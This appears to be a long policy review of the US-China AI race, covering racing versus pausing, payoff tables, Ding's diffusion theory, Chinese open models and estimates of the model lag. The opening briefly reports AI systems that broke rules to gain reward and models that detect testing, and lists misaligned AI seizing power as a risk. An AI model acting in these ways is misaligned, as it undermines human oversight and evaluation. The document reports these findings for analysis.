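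Rendall and colleagues cite the danger of losing control as an objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. The plan works only if the government in charge wants to use the lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and models that can often tell when someone is testing them. This evidence shows that current alignment methods are unreliable, but not how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it does not exist.

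Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to make the case less dependent on that question. They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses aligned AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from obtaining AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
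- People gradually hand over power to AI systems because competition penalises those who refuse, even though each system does what its owner wants.

Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. It could make the second worse, since an obedient AI is a better tool for a dictator. The others depend partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which change slowly, and training a better model would not speed them up much. But it is less clear that an international race causes all of them. Even without a foreign rival, companies in a single country could compete until people had handed over most decisions to AI.

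Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when it is. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Advocates of speed reply that stronger models are better subjects for alignment research and can do some of the work themselves. Both arguments could be right, and which matters more depends on how much alignment work is needed. If very little is needed, the lost time and the inability to stop don't matter much.

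### Two payoff tables

Racing can be rational even when it is very dangerous, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be as bad for the United States as losing control. The United States should then build one, because the risk is lower. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup at home, which would make building more dangerous. It also treats the 20% as fixed, though Katzke and Futerman hope that an agreement could reduce it.

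Whether such an agreement could last depends on which kind of game the two countries are playing. The tables here are the first and last of four that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the choice. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
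|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

A *stag hunt*, or *trust dilemma*, is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each be tempted to chase a hare alone. If B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back and only 3 by racing. Each side does better by racing only if the other races, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to hold back.

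Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first table to the last in three steps. First, the dangers of a race reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about whether a winner could dominate its rivals then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5. The game is therefore a stag hunt only if a country that races alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint. Showing that a race between two countries would be terrible does not establish this.

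Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner could dominate its rivals, so they need to show that even a country that raced alone would probably be attacked, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. This is plausible if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, a country with no rival close behind could take the necessary precautions and benefit from winning. The prisoner's dilemma would then fit better than the stag hunt, unless war or a coup were likely enough to outweigh that benefit. The rule-breaking by current AI systems is only modest evidence for the stag hunt, because those systems are much weaker than a superintelligence.

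Even in a stag hunt, holding back may require a lot of trust. With the payoffs above, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. Katzke and Futerman argue that even very imperfect verification could therefore be enough, since mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. But the confidence A needs also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that payoff were −10 instead of 0, A would need to be about 85% sure that B would hold back. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who believes that the winner will dominate everyone else should assign a very low payoff to holding back alone.

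### The case for a halt

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The American Enterprise Institute objected that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a halt would be in each country's own interest.

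In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get −C, where C is the severity of the disaster. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Luck also affects who wins.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and luck matters only a little. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.50. A state that races against a pausing rival expects 0.57 when C is 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.45 when C is 2, which makes it a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when C is about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Someone who thinks losing control means human extinction might set C much higher than that.

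A lead can make a mutual pause harder to maintain. Suppose C is still 2, but one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause. The leader would then pause whatever its rival did, but the laggard would race, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. The laggard would keep to a mutual pause only if C were above about 3.6. This is a problem for Anthropic's expectation that safety talks will go better when the American lead is large.

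The "pause" in this model is temporary. If both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, but safely. The model also uses the same 15% for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so it cannot represent a world where alignment is easy and racing saves a lot of time at little risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They suggest adding a third choice, to continue more carefully. Amodei's proposed speed limits would be an example.

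Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a halt more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, while a mutual halt requires China's leaders to be afraid too.

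Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leonard Dung is an author of three of the four and two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, makes a separate criticism in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", arguing that the supposed race between the two countries is largely an American story. He writes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for it in China's public rhetoric, its known investment or the way it concentrates resources. Beijing's main plans stress using AI throughout the economy.

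In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that American companies are racing to build it, even though China is not. If so, competition among those companies could lead them to neglect safety even if China did nothing.

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", a study of technology companies and investors as power brokers in the supposed race. One of them used it as the basis for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the story through a decade of lobbying. Some of its examples are:

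| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's SB 1047 bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety testing |
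| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions in its advice on the government's AI plan | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State AI laws would give China a chance to surge ahead | Fewer state laws |

Transformer reports that an official who looked into Altman's claim concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Military suppliers gave similar warnings when asking for a larger Pentagon AI budget. During the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms race story as a critical asset that brings American AI companies government patronage.

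This is good evidence that companies used the story to their advantage, but not that the story is false. It is also weak evidence that the lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon might have bought the same systems without warnings about China, and the article does not compare these campaigns with similar ones that didn't mention China. There was also no single campaign, since Anthropic invokes the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

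The story of an AI race began partly with a 2017 document in which China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The document was evidence of China's ambitions in AI that American officials could see without hearing it from lobbyists, though it was not a plan to build superintelligence first.

Transformer discloses its own interests. Its editor is another of the study's authors, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving also funded two of the think tanks that the article connects to Biden's chip controls, so the article's account includes its funder's allies.

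### If China races anyway

Many Americans believe that if the United States slows down, China won't. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls this "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The belief deserves a better answer, because in both payoff tables racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Even if the race began as a lobbyists' sales pitch, it may be real by now, and if China has started to believe in it, an American president would still have to deal with that. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American attempts to slow Chinese AI lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

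Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the other side does. They think this case is unrealistic, because no government is certain to race and American restraint would make China less likely to do so. But restraint would have this effect only to the extent that China is reacting to the United States, and it may change little if China builds advanced AI mainly for its own economic reasons.

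There is some evidence that China does react. In the summer of 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is only one participant's remark, but the missile gap shows that beliefs about a rival can drive a very large build-up.

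The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection of essays, warns that the accuracy of the arms race story matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling, according to a summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. If the game is a stag hunt, beliefs can push two countries from mutual restraint into a race, so credible reassurance, backed by ways to check compliance, could help them return to restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would not help, because each country would race even if it fully trusted the other.

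Some measures make sense whether or not China races. Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States share its solutions to alignment problems, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because these devices do not make the weapons more powerful. Better alignment would make China's AI safer, but it could also make it more useful to the Chinese government and army. People who fear losing control of AI more than losing to China would accept that, but probably not those who want the lead for the power it gives the United States over its rivals.

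## The view that wide adoption will decide the contest

People on both sides of the debate over racing assume that much depends on who first builds the most powerful AI. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's paper on 2028, doubts this because of how earlier technologies changed the balance of power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the country that gains most from a new technology is the one that uses it most widely, which is often not the country that invented it.

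### Ding's theory and its cases

A *general-purpose technology* is one, like electricity, that keeps improving, has uses in many industries and makes other inventions more useful. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use across an economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding points out that the potential users of a general-purpose technology come from nearly every sector. A country that adopts one widely therefore becomes more productive in most of what it does, whereas dominating a single new industry brings gains mainly in that industry.

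The gains come slowly because someone has to work out what the technology can do for a bakery or a shipyard, adapt it, and train people to run it. Most of the people who do this work don't need to be brilliant scientists, but a country needs many of them. Ding calls the schools, degrees and training schemes that produce them *skill infrastructure*, and treats it as the main reason some countries adopt a technology faster than others.

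Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain led because mechanisation spread across many industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught engineering in evening lectures. In the second, in the late 19th century, Germany had the leading chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. American manufacturers used machine tools (machines that cut and shape metal), interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries.

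In the third industrial revolution, Japanese companies of the 1980s led in consumer electronics and other new industries. Scholars who thought that power comes from dominating such industries had reason to expect Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had more people trained in software, and that this spread produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

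*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Reviewer David Kang doubts that computers had much to do with Japan's failure to match the American economy. He argues that Japan, with far fewer people, would have needed a much higher income per head than the United States, and that its governments then failed to carry out reforms. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

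Those two figures cannot use the same measure. Ding himself estimates that Japan had about half the American population, so with 85% of the American income per head, its economy would have been about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strength of the yen at the time. Kang's objection still mostly holds, and the Japanese case supports the theory less than it seems to.

Daniel Drezner raises a more practical problem. Ding can identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight, but a government has to bet on one before its effects are visible and then wait decades for the result. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary. He adds that even short-sighted governments can avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. The theory is also mainly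 about economic power, so even if it is right, a country might gain a military advantage from AI long before its offices and factories adopt it.

### China's several races

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. Others who stress adoption are less confident. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and a race to AGI. But Chan said China is concentrating instead on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical machines, while also trying to make its own chips. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, where Chan is a fellow, presents the same case in much the same words, so the two texts amount to one opinion.

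Chinese developers try to get more out of each chip. Many of their models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The developers also store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies use these methods too, but Chinese companies depend on them more because they have fewer chips and less money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

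JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that in most uses, a model that is 90% as capable and much cheaper will beat a better one that fewer customers can afford. This is plausible for sorting customers' emails, but less so for work in which mistakes are expensive or that only the better model can finish.

China has a large lead in factory hardware. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in his column *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But many factory robots repeat a fixed movement without using AI, and Chan ranks American companies first in self-driving cars and among the best in models for controlling robots. China's clearest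 advantage is therefore in making the machines cheaply and in large numbers.

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services abroad, especially in emerging markets. JPMorganChase expects countries that build on Chinese systems to also adopt Chinese technical standards and ideas about data governance. But using Chinese technology does not always have that effect. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, but Airbnb is still an American company subject to American law.

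### AI Plus

The Chinese government's main adoption programme is AI Plus, which the State Council set out in 2025. It promotes the use of AI in fields including scientific research, manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Such national plans guide public investment and set priorities for local governments. Some local governments, for example, have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. Froman contrasts this with the United States, where adoption depends on what companies find profitable.

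Froman says China's 14th Five-Year Plan set targets for AI to reach 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035. But that plan covered only 2021 to 2025, and the numbers appear to come from AI Plus. There, the 70% and 90% refer to the use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, which is much easier to achieve than rebuilding whole industries around AI. AI Plus gives no percentage for 2035, only a general goal of an economy and society based on AI.

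AI Plus largely fits Ding's theory, since it promotes the use of AI in many sectors at once. But China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes robotics a target industry, which is closer to the approach that Ding thinks failed Germany and Japan.

Officials with targets to meet may also count very shallow use as adoption. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed the book in Drezner and colleagues' collection, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. China's industry ministry estimated that over 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025, but a single camera that checks for defects might be enough to qualify. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, because China can put up buildings and power lines faster than it can obtain advanced servers.

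### Why companies give their models away

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. They earn nothing from the downloads but hope to make money by hosting the models on their own clouds, fitting them into customers' software and providing support. Alibaba, which released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, has a large cloud business that can profit this way.

The policy also suits the Chinese government. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese policy documents promote openness to attract developers, shape technical standards and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Open weights help reduce that dependence because no foreign company or government can take back a model that a user has already downloaded.

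JPMorganChase argues that each deployment also produces data and feedback that improve Chinese AI. This is true when customers use the developer's own cloud. A developer learns little from a copy of its model running on somebody else's computers, but it can study the modified versions that people publish. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 modified versions on a public leaderboard. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, especially among small models. Some of that advantage is luck, since the best of several hundred attempts will usually score well, but outsiders are doing at least some of the developers' work for free.

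Giving models away is also expensive. American companies keep most of their best models closed and earn far more from them. JPMorganChase reports that some Chinese companies now publish certain models and charge for access to more advanced ones. If this continues, open release may turn out to be something companies do to win customers while they are behind and give up as they catch up.

### Did American restrictions encourage open models?

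Jin and colleagues also examined whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, AI research papers, evidence of which ones had company authors, and the text of American patents.

Their main test uses *forks*, the copies developers make of a software project to work on themselves. They counted forks per project per week for the five weeks before and after each of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, and the tighter rules of October 2023 and December 2024. They compared Chinese with American developers, and projects related to language models with other software, to separate a turn towards open AI from a general change in coding activity.

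Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted access to computing power.

The "Chinese" group may include many developers outside China. Jin and colleagues guessed developers' locations from the time of day, assigning forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese group also includes forks made during the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The five weeks after the December 2024 rules also include the release of DeepSeek's V3 model, which would have attracted developers even without the rules. Jin and colleagues present the result as an association, and it is fairly weak.

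They also report that after the 2022 controls, China turned towards research on saving computing power, such as compressing models. But they measured this by the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on this subject. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so that difference could have widened even if Chinese researchers' interests had not changed.

Their evidence on where Chinese models have spread is more useful. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese open models in their papers at roughly similar rates, and company researchers in each country show only a modest preference for models from home. American patents hardly mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use these models but prefer not to say so in legal documents. Timing could explain part of the gap, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after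 filing, and DeepSeek became widely known only in January 2025.

### Comparing adoption in the two countries

The available figures point in different directions, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | United States | China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | Whether the robots use AI |
| Companies' spending on AI in 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | Whether anyone uses what they build |
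| Businesses' use of cloud computing | Twice the Chinese rate | Half the American rate | AI that runs on a company's own computers |
| Downloads of open models | Level in 2025, behind by April 2026 | Level in 2025, ahead by April 2026 | Closed models, and what people do with a download |

The spending figures come from JPMorganChase, the robot figures from Froman and the cloud comparison from Ding. JPMorganChase cites estimates that the two countries reached parity in model downloads in 2025, while Chan testified that China led in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to Brookings, new models built on Chinese ones have also begun to outnumber those built on American ones. These counts exclude the most popular American models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the public cannot download them.

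The Chinese ministry's 60% figure for firms covers only large manufacturers. A survey of American businesses of every size would count a corner shop and a carmaker equally, so it would probably give a much lower number even if American manufacturers used AI just as much. Counts of individual users are also hard to compare. China blocks American models, so its users are spread across domestic apps. Many Chinese phones and cars also have built-in AI assistants, and their owners may not think of themselves as AI users when surveyed.

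Ding's confidence in the United States relies on software skills and business adoption, while Chan's concern about China relies more on downloads and factories. A better test would be how much AI raises each country's output. JPMorganChase found in May 2026 that the gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared in economy-wide figures.

### Whether AI would spread faster than electricity

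In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by progress in AI itself. Their post announces a new research organisation and offers no new evidence for this view. Two of them had made the same argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they argued that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people. If they are right, a country that quickly reorganises its hospitals, companies and government offices could gain more from AI than a rival whose best model is six months ahead.

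Many people who work on AI instead believe that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which will transform the world very shortly after it arrives (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Unlike electricity, advanced AI might help to install itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, redesigning the work and teaching the staff. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, asked whether AI might drive its own diffusion in this way, but Ding did not address the question in his reply.

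This is a serious problem for Ding's theory. If diffusion is slow mainly because engineers are scarce, AI that can do engineers' work would remove the cause, and a country could make up for weak universities by running more AI. How much AI it could run would depend on its chips and electricity, so the contest over adoption would become a contest over compute again. The United States has more chips, but China generated more than twice as much electricity in 2025.

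Kapoor and colleagues would answer that a shortage of engineers is only one cause of delay. A hospital has to test a system on patients, a regulator has to approve it, and someone has to accept liability when it fails. Managers may resist a change that makes their own jobs unnecessary. Superintelligence could shorten many of these steps, but not a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and much of the work of running an organisation is open-ended.

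The answer is convincing for hospitals, and for much of the economy under present laws. Like Ding's reply to Anthropic, it is weaker for hacking and AI research, where small groups can adopt a new model immediately. A government that feared defeat could also suspend the rules that slow adoption elsewhere. The history of electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI will make either country much richer, but not to how soon a few thousand people in a laboratory or military command could use it.

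## How large the American lead is and whether chip controls preserve it

The American lead in AI matters most to users who can adopt a new model immediately. In 2026, estimates of that lead ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months, and much of the difference came from how people measured it.

### Turning a score into months

Testers measure the American lead in months by giving American and Chinese models the same tasks and finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. The lead is the time between the two models' releases.

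The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, V4 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

CAISI combined the benchmarks into one score by adapting item response theory, a method for comparing students who take an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI fits these values to all the results and scales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, while GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5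 would succeed about 93% of the time.

American progress comes in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the lag looks too short when measured from the American model just above and too long when measured from the one just below. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's results.

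The date of the comparison can matter even more. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March and OpenAI's o3 of April. That put it three to four months behind. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 when it was released in December, but American models had reached about that level eight months earlier. The margin of error is also large. Qwen3's range runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which is more than five months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI finds the frontier advances.

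### The estimates of 2026

American models held the record from 2023 through December 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch's 2026 figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is now nearly a comparison of China with the United States because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a similar comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covered only hacking ability. Stanford University's AI Index gives the gap as a percentage, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on nine sets of economically useful tasks, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the firm's results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July.

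| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford AI Index, April 2026 | The best model from each country | 2.7% |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
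| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American model | 57 points against 60 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |

The Artificial Analysis scores imply the shortest lag. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, beat Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June, so by the usual method K3 was only a few weeks behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the common belief that China was six to twelve months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

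Others who looked at K3 disagreed, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He also notes that a preliminary, unofficial score puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in Epoch AI's index, so it may not even have been a surprise.

Percentages are the least useful of these measures because they depend on where a scale starts. DeepSeek V3.2 was about eight months behind on Epoch AI's index and scored 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V4 was also about eight months behind on CAISI's scale, but scored 37% below GPT-5.5. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at about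 3%. A falling percentage on the same scale is some evidence that China is catching up, but it does not show how many months behind China still is.

### Why the estimates disagree

A model can be ahead on one kind of task and far behind on another. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in web-page coding, based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

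The gap was also wide in hacking. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a British and American government study, measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 still completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it is a capable attacker of weakly defended systems.

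Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. On three mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 because both answered nearly everything correctly. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks or publish only favorable results. DeepSeek's own report showed V4 matching American models that were then about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. It has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. But the British institute found that V4's hacking ability was between those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5,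 which came out in November 2025. That implies a lag of five to eight months, which is roughly consistent with CAISI's estimate.

Cost can narrow the gap or widen it. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it in one popular ranking. However, Mowshowitz observes that all K3's benchmark results come from its maximum effort setting, which typically generates far more text than Fable 5 or Sol does in similar tests, and that extra text can reduce the savings from a low price per word.

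All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can use or test. When only selected partners had access to Anthropic's Mythos, for example, comparisons of public releases left out the company's best model. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the public one, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

A month of lag may also represent a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI puts the lag for open-weight models in 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The likely explanation is that the frontier has recently moved faster or in bigger jumps. Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now" makes the same point about K3.

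The best evidence suggests that, among models released by the summer of 2026, Chinese models lagged American ones by four to eight months. The lag was shorter in some kinds of coding and longer in hacking and difficult mathematics.

### The gap in computing power

The American lead over China is far larger in compute than in model quality. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the more important American advantage was the total number and quality of its chips. The prediction was premature, but the distinction between model quality and total compute is still useful, because a country needs much more compute to run millions of copies of an excellent model and carry out thousands of experiments for the next one than to train that model once.

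Chinese companies owned a small share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. American developers also have more money. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in the latest AI Index, and Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Chan, more than Alibaba's budget for three years.

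China's main hope of closing the gap is Huawei, which ships nearly as many AI chips within China as Nvidia does. But Nvidia's chips are more powerful, and Nvidia also sells them in the rest of the world. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

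Huawei's production depends on the foundry SMIC. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC does not publish its output of AI chips. Huawei's shipments in China give a rough idea of that output, though some of those chips may contain stockpiled parts. Memory also limits production, since the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024.

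*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them. Its newest clusters connect 15,488 chips with optical cables.

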